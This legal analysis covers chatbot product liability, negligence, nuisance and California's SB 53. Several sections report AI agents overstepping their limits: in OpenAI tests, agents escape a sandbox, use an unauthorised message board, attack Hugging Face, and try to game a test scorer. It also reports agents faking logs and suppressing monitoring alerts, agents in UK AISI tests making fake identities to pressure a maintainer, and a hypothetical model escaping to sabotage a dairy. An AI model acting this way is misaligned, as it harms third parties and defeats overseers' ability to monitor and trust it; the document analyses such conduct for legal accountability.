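Developers often argue that strict liability doesn't cover chatbots because a chatbot is a service or its answers are information. The information argument has good support in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), in which two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product. A chatbot can resemble the book, but it can also resemble an aeronautical chart, which the court distinguished from the book and other courts had treated as a product. The court also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

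The best-known ruling on chatbots came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the chatbot app Character.AI, died by suicide. The judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, and held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in it, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the app's output was protected speech.

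Access mattered to the negligence claim in the same case. The judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI to the public and were in a position to control that risk. According to Garcia's complaint, the app's founders had earlier built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused in 2021 to let them release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and launched Character.AI about a year later. While LaMDA stayed inside Google, Google had no public user to whom it could owe that duty. But the judge let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component of the app, so developers that supply models to partners could face similar claims.

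The court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true because the case hadn't reached trial. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the defendants failed to get an early appeal in July 2025. Character.AI later settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026), so no appeals court will review the decision. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as part of a trend in which judges look at how a design functions and reject the blanket argument that software can't be a product. Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

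In California, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, makes strict liability claims over ChatGPT's design and warnings, and parallel negligence claims. OpenAI's defence, quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, includes the argument that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In February 2026, the California Superior Court coordinated twelve suits, including the Raines', as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The coordination did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

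A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit while a state case over the mother's death continued. Both suits include strict liability claims. The state case shows that such claims can be brought over the death of someone other than the user.

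OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company made this argument when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether strict liability covers language models, since courts have often seen software as a service. Even a large verdict may not settle the question. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* says courts are still deciding whether such features are products.

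More cases are coming. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October. For now, a developer that offers a chatbot to the public should expect a judge to take a design claim seriously, though no one can be very confident that such a claim would survive an appeal.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the US Senate, would settle whether AI systems are products by treating them as products nationwide, and it would let injured people sue in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee.

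The bill defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that builds an AI system for its own use. But strict liability under the bill depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and a design claim normally requires proof that a better design was possible at that time. A company that never sold or distributed its model would therefore avoid most of the bill's liability.

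Under the bill, liability for warnings depends on what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product "left the developer's control", but a hosted model never leaves it. A judge could use the launch date, which would let the developer ignore whatever it learned later, or the date of each conversation, which would require it to keep its warnings up to date. The date of each conversation seems more sensible, but the bill doesn't specify it.

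The bill would also change what a developer owes expert partners. Under it, warnings would be assessed by what an ordinary user of the product knows, so if every user is a virologist, the developer could presumably write them for virologists. But the bill counts financial injury as harm and forbids contracts that unreasonably limit the developer's liability, so partners could recover losses that they now have to negotiate over.

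### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products, and member states must write it into their own law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a European judge may also have to separate a model's design from its answers. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts consider the needs of the product's intended users and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

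Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A partner company therefore can't recover its own losses this way, but an injured employee or customer can recover theirs.

Under EU rules, a manufacturer isn't liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Putting it into service means first using it there in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market. On that wording, a developer might put a model into service just by using it for commercial work at its Dublin office, though testing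 an unfinished prototype probably wouldn't count. The EU rules could therefore be stricter on internal use than the American ones, but an injured person would still have to link the harm to a defect.

An older case supports a broad reading. Hospitals in the Danish county of Aarhus made their own fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a defect in it ruined a kidney intended for Henning Veedfald. The test at the time was whether the producer had put the product into circulation, and the county argued that it hadn't because the fluid never left its control. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2001, reasoning that the product didn't have to leave the hospital because the patient had come there. Users come to a hosted model in much the same way.

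Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer made or supplied it outside any commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby should qualify. A company that publishes weights to attract customers probably doesn't, and a licence that bans certain uses may mean the model isn't open-source. A free chatbot can also be commercial if its developer takes users' personal data in return and uses it for more than security or compatibility. A company that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable for defects in the model.

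Under the directive's state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer also isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by not looking for defects. Member states can remove this defence for some products.

### Whether continuing control should increase liability

The directive's rules on control treat hosted models and published weights quite differently.

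| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| When must the model be safe? | For as long as the developer controls it | Mainly at release |
| Which knowledge counts for the state-of-the-art defence? | Whatever people could discover while the developer controls it | Mainly what people could discover at release |
| What if the model needs a safety update? | The developer is liable for harm from a missing update | The developer isn't liable if a user ignores an update it supplied |

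A developer may still have control after publishing a model, contrary to the assumption in the second column, because the directive counts the ability to supply updates as control. The developer can always post a new version, but it can't replace the old one on other people's computers.

Suppose two companies release similar models in March, one as a hosted service and the other as open weights. In June, researchers find a previously undiscoverable fault that makes both models give dangerous advice about mixing medicines. Neither company acts, and in September each model injures someone. The hosting company can't use the state-of-the-art defence, because researchers had found the fault while it still controlled the model, while the other company can argue that nobody could have found the fault in March, when it released the weights. The company that kept the power to fix its model is more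 likely to pay, so the law seems to penalise the more cautious form of release.

American law raises a similar worry. The judge in Garcia relied partly on the defendants' ability to control the risk, and judges can order a host to use that ability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend sued. Such an order could not stop someone running downloaded weights. A host also sees its users' conversations, so a claimant can argue that the host should have noticed the danger.

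The best reply is that a hosting company can avoid much of this liability by using its control over the model. In the example, the company had from June to September to fix the fault for every user at once. It pays because it did nothing, and an injured person would find it hard to accept a smaller payment because another company had made its own model impossible to fix. A host can also use its logs in its defence, for instance to show that a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

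Evidence rules offer some protection too. In federal court, a claimant generally can't use a developer's later safety improvements to a model to prove that the earlier version was defective. California's courts don't apply that protection to strict liability claims, so a company deciding how quickly to change ChatGPT risks having the change used as evidence against it.

Another reply is that publishing weights is a design decision. An injured person could argue that hosting the model was a reasonable alternative design, because it would have let the developer correct the fault. If courts accepted this, developers could no longer easily reduce their liability by giving up control. But courts might also treat nearly every open release of a capable model as defective, and the public could lose the benefits of outside auditing and competition. Courts are usually reluctant to condemn a whole category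 of product, and they would probably want evidence that the particular model was too dangerous to publish.

The objection identifies a real gap, but reducing the host's duties would be a poor way to close it. It makes more sense to protect hosts that fix faults promptly, and to ask developers what they did about foreseeable risks before they gave up control. A developer's liability is lowest when it keeps a model to itself, jumps when it starts serving customers, and may fall again when it publishes the weights, so liability doesn't rise steadily with access.

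### Larch and an infusion pump

While only its own engineers use Larch, the developer has distributed nothing and faces no strict liability in the United States. Giving the 20 research groups access probably doesn't change that, as long as they are testing Larch and the developer isn't using the programme to sell it.

Supplying Larch to the 50 companies does change it, if a court accepts that Larch is a product. One of the companies makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. Larch finds a flaw in a pump's software and writes a repair that makes the pump give a patient too much morphine. The patient has never heard of Larch, but can sue the pump maker and argue that Larch was defective as well. Larch's developer can point out that the pump maker's engineers knew they had to test any new code. That may answer a complaint about warnings, but not the complaint that Larch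 produced a dangerous repair and reported that it was safe. If the patient is in Lyon and the developer first supplied Larch to the EU after 9 December 2026, the directive applies.

Once anyone can open an account, the company has to write its warnings for people who know nothing about software or viruses, including children. It also has to keep fixing Larch for as long as it runs the service.

When the company publishes the weights, it remains responsible for the design it released. It can't claim the European exemption for free software if it published them to win business. If someone removes the safeguards and causes harm, the company will blame the modification, and the injured person will reply that everyone in the industry knew how easily the safeguards could be removed. If researchers find a fault in the pump repairs a month later, the company can post a corrected version and a warning,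 but it can't find out which hospitals are still running the old version.

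## Harm done by a model that was not released

A developer that supplies its model to nobody can avoid strict product liability, but it may still have to pay the people its model harms. Negligence, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and public nuisance are older kinds of claim that don't require a sale or release. There was little reason to apply them to an unreleased AI model until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI over the break-in that November.

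### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed them a duty to take care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.
3. The breach caused the harm.
4. The harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible by default for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, and judges need a good reason to make an exception. This duty can extend to people who never came near the property. In Kesner v. Superior Court (2016), workers carried asbestos fibres home on their clothes, and relatives became ill. The California Supreme Court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to the people who lived with their workers.

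An English case is an even closer parallel to an AI laboratory. In Weller v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute (1965), a judge had to decide who could sue if a cattle virus escaped from a research institute through carelessness. The institute had not supplied the virus to anyone, but the judge held that it owed a duty to farmers whose cattle might catch it, though not to auctioneers who lost business when the cattle markets closed.

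The auctioneers' problem could be serious for victims of an AI model. When a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses in negligence. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may spend heavily on investigators without losing anything that a court counts as property. Courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts.

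Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that they took reasonable care.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

For a few activities, the person in charge must pay for any harm that results, even if they were careful. The rule goes back to Rylands v. Fletcher (1868). A Lancashire mill owner had a reservoir built, and the water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because anyone who brings onto land something likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it there at their own risk.

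California courts have applied a similar rule to a pest controller whose poison gas drifted out of a basement and made a man in a neighbouring shop ill (Luthringer v. Moore, 1948). They also applied it to Lockheed, which damaged a neighbour's water supply by firing a rocket motor on its own land, even though the firing was only a test (Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion, 1967).

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common use. California judges usually weigh six factors from an older test, including whether the activity suits its location and its value to the community.

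Few companies test frontier models for hacking ability, so the activity isn't common. A claimant would have more difficulty showing that the testing is dangerous even with reasonable care. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a chemical leak from a railway tank car because ordinary care could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage that care. Evidence that a developer missed an obvious precaution therefore weakens the case for strict liability. The rule also requires physical harm, which many break-ins don't cause. Courts haven't yet applied the rule to testing an AI model, and I expect them to start with negligence.

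### Public nuisance

A public nuisance in California is, roughly, something that harms health or interferes with the enjoyment of life or property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference has to be substantial and unreasonable. Public officials can sue to have a nuisance stopped or cleaned up without showing that the state itself has lost anything. In most of the classic examples, such as a tannery or a smoking factory, the source stayed on the owner's land while its smell or smoke spread beyond it, and only the owner could stop it.

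Officials have since brought nuisance claims against companies that sell products. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for the insides of homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for businesses, asked a California appeal court to intervene after a trial judge allowed a nuisance claim against PepsiCo over a lawful product. In January 2026 the court declined to review the ruling at that stage. A common objection to these cases is that a seller no longer controls the product when it does harm. A developer testing a model on its own computers can't raise this objection, because it still controls the model.

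### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model could attack software. Only a few staff used the research model, which did most of the damage, and OpenAI never intended to release it. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

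Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

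The trouble started with tasks that were impossible by mistake. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours they had found a way to produce passing answers, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents.

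The investigators had six days on the premises. OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could redact information that wasn't public, and they relied on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the record, so the counts of 1,200 and 700 are estimates. OpenAI's own report supports the main finding that the company's agents did it. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

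According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

For a negligence claim, the weeks before the attack matter more than the attack. OpenAI's report gives this history:

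- In May, agents in training left one another notes, and by 26 May some had got onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at the time.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. They took it offline and made repairs.
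- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. The next day, agents set up a new message board.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand the importance of the message board before the attack. Even if so, courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. OpenAI also describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in AI research, which makes it harder to call the agents' motive unforeseeable.

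OpenAI's best argument, and a good one, is that it had to switch off the safeguards because a hacking test with them on wouldn't measure what the model can do. But OpenAI later found that its normal product setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. That is a reason to contain a model better when testing it without those safeguards.

### People v. OpenAI

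Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the filing is 31 pages long. Bonta is suing for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He didn't need to claim negligence because the state isn't seeking compensation for an injury of its own.

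In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections while experimenting with and training its models". He also says OpenAI told the public that it ran such tests under strict control, which would make those statements misleading.

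Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total is hard to interpret without details, because losing control could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give him those details and answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

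| Subject | What OpenAI accepts | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | The attack was predictable |
| Safeguards | It switched some off for the tests | It did so without adequate containment or monitoring |
| Warnings | Some early signs could have led to a faster response | It ignored or missed signs because it put growth ahead of safety |
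| Discovery | It investigated an internal alert, found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company | By its own account, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack |
| Public statements | It has published reports on the incident | It misled customers and the public about its safety practices |

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

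A developer might win sympathy by showing that other laboratories also skipped a precaution, but that wouldn't be much of a defence to negligence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried a working radio then, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

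OpenAI has better arguments against the nuisance claim. The July attack hit one main victim and a few others, so Bonta has to show that the danger extends to a considerable number of people. He argues that the testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. OpenAI can also say that it has already fixed the problem, which would leave less for a judge to abate. More than 80 incidents, if serious, would strongly counter both arguments.

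The unfair competition claim depends partly on what OpenAI had said. A developer that promises careful testing and doesn't deliver it can face a claim for deception. The state has less basis for that claim if the developer never mentioned its internal tests, which creates an awkward incentive to say less about them. However, the law also bans unfair practices, and that ban doesn't require a false statement.

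Bonta wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change how OpenAI tests models. He also wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The orders probably matter more than the money. If a judge counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents and two defendants would come to $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI, though counting misleading statements to customers could make the total much larger.

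As of early December, no court had ruled on the allegations. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit had already filed a separate suit in California in September over the same attack. A separate question is whether OpenAI also had to report the attack under SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

The main model in the attack was still a research prototype. Kwon and Casper define internal use as beginning once a system is doing real work, so their definition, and any statute built on it, might not cover the attack. Negligence and nuisance law do not have this gap. However, an attack during a hacking test with safeguards off is weak evidence of how a model behaves when the developer's engineers use it to write code. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, provides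 a little evidence on internal use, noting that OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### When an outsider runs the test

OpenAI built the model, designed the sandbox and watched the alerts, so there was no one else obvious to blame. But when a developer grants research access, a different organisation may run the model.

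In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its hacking tests had targeted real people and organisations. The institute had run the test 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (figures quoted in Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project, and agents created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*).

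According to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, the institute had chosen to test the models with internet access on and misuse filters off. No customer could buy the models in that form. In October the institute said that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). So a clearer briefing from the tester probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

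In some other incidents at Anthropic, the test setup looks more at fault. Anthropic found four of these in hacking tests that a single outside partner had built. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

A sensible division of responsibility would make the tester and the developer each answer for what they control. The tester decides whether the model can reach the internet, who watches it and when to stop. It should have to justify giving the model internet access, and should notice quickly if the model contacts a stranger. The developer trained the model and knows most about how it behaves, so it should tell the tester about any tendency to break out of tests. Before giving the tester access to a version without safeguards, it should also check that the tester can contain it. If the model runs on the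 developer's computers, the developer can also monitor requests and cut them off, so it keeps part of the responsibility throughout the test.

The law may not divide liability neatly between the developer and the tester. In California, a victim can usually recover all of its economic losses from any one of the defendants whose negligence caused them, and that defendant then has to seek the others' shares from them. A contract between developer and tester can settle who finally pays, but it doesn't bind the victim. A developer that hires a tester normally isn't liable for the tester's negligence, but courts often make an exception for work that carries special dangers. If the tester is an American federal agency, it may be immune from a suit over how it chose to design the test, which would leave the developer as the only one to sue.

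Making either side pay for damage could discourage outside testing. A small evaluator can't pay for the damage from a serious break-in, and a developer that has to pay for every evaluator's mistake will let fewer of them in. Wijk and colleagues say that while drafting their report they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers, but they stand by their findings. Still, the UK incident is a better argument for agreeing in advance who monitors a test and who can stop it than for having fewer outside tests, since OpenAI's agents did far more damage with no outsider involved.

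### Larch gets out

Suppose engineers switch off the safeguards on Larch, an unreleased model, to test how well it attacks software. A week earlier, they had restarted the test despite an alert showing Larch probing the edge of its sandbox. This time Larch gets onto the internet and shuts down the refrigeration at a dairy in Fresno.

The dairy can sue for negligence, since its spoiled milk is property damage and the ignored alert is good evidence of carelessness. A café that had no milk for a week probably can't recover its lost sales. The dairy could also claim that testing Larch was abnormally dangerous, but the company would reply that pausing the test after the alert would have prevented the damage. That reply would come close to admitting negligence. If Larch had threatened refrigeration across the state, the attorney general could ask a judge to order better containment, even if no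 milk had spoiled.

If one of the 20 research groups had been running the test, the dairy could sue the group for leaving the internet connected and the company for not passing on what it had learned from the alert. Neither could use the fact that Larch wasn't for sale as a defense.

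## Frontier AI laws: what each access level triggers

Frontier AI laws set out some of a developer's duties in advance, whereas under negligence law a developer often learns what it should have done after someone has been hurt. Legislators wrote frontier AI laws mainly with public release in mind, but the American ones also contain rules for models that no outsider can use.

### What California counts as deployment

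California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the law can cover a company before its model is fully trained. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

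SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The one exception is when a developer gives a third party the model mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it.

Giving a single outside customer access to a model counts as deployment, whether or not the customer pays and whether it gets the weights or only a login. The developer's own employees presumably aren't third parties, so a company with 5,000 engineers could let all of them use a model without deploying it.

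Deploying a new or substantially modified model triggers a transparency report, which the developer must publish on its website no later than deployment. The report includes basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions.

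SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Because it covers storage, the definition is a little like the select agent rules.

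### What California requires before deployment

Several of SB 53's duties don't depend on deployment. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", though the statute doesn't define "extensively".

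The framework must also describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering. SB 53 sets no minimum standard of security, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that a developer's announced practices become legally binding. A developer that promises little is therefore at less risk of fines than one that promises a lot and falls short.

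A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even about a model they have never released.

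Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disagreed and told Fortune (2026) that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

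### Larch under SB 53

Suppose Larch is above the computing threshold and its developer is large. While only the company's engineers use Larch, the company must have a published framework that covers it, but needn't tell the public that Larch exists. The company sends its summaries to the state. If Larch's knowledge of viruses poses a catastrophic risk, the company must manage that risk as its framework describes.

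Giving 20 research groups access to Larch so that they can evaluate it isn't deployment. This exception depends on the purpose of the access, so it doesn't cover every academic. If the company lets a university laboratory use Larch to design vaccines, the laboratory is an ordinary user and the company has deployed Larch.

The 50 companies use Larch to search their own software for flaws, so giving them access is deployment, and the developer has to publish a transparency report even though the public can't use the model. The developer might argue that the programme is a preview and that the companies send back useful comments. That argument would probably fail, because the test in SB 53 is the *primary* purpose of the access, and most of the companies want Larch to fix their own software. A short trial in which five companies only look for Larch's faults would be harder to classify.

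The company may not need to write another report when it opens Larch to the public. SB 53 requires one for a new or substantially modified model, and Larch will be neither unless the company has changed it a lot for the launch. The company must explain in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial, so it largely sets its own test. The same rules apply when it publishes the weights, after which the part of the framework about unreleased weights no longer applies to Larch.

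Under California law, the important step is expanding access from evaluators to the first real user. Going from 50 users to 50 million can matter far more for safety, but it may not add to what the developer has to publish.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 covers incidents involving models that nobody has deployed, so the lack of a release didn't excuse OpenAI from reporting its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Whether it had to report depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

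1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. That category has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

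A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the duty to report arguably didn't apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might just have used every available means to solve the task. The public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

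Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear case of deceiving whoever is supposed to read it, so this part of the definition is easier to meet now than in July.

The exception for evaluations is also narrow, covering only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore describes the exception too broadly when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

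The remaining requirement is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. An attack with no injuries and limited costs falls far short of 50 casualties. But the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as dangerous conduct, and the agents did both. According to a report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), they carried out 17,600 hacking actions in about four days. An official could reasonably conclude that this showed an increased risk.

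State officials concluded otherwise. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The Assembly's background paper for that hearing described reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that could have applied. Snow may still be right, but the question is less clear than he made it sound, and no court has considered it.

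The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. A report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, the day after it worked out that its agents were probably responsible. A report filed on the fifteenth day would have come two weeks after that disclosure and could have contained less information.

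Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a developer often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until someone has investigated, and reporting is supposed to start that investigation. They would base the duty to report on whether an incident is unexpected, reveals a dangerous ability or exposes a security failure. The company could send a brief notice first and the details later. This could flood the state with trivial reports, and a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But a notice takes very little work compared with investigating a break-in at another company.

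In the lawsuit over the attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. If the allegation is true and those policies include its published framework, the failure would violate SB 53 even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

### Changes under way in California

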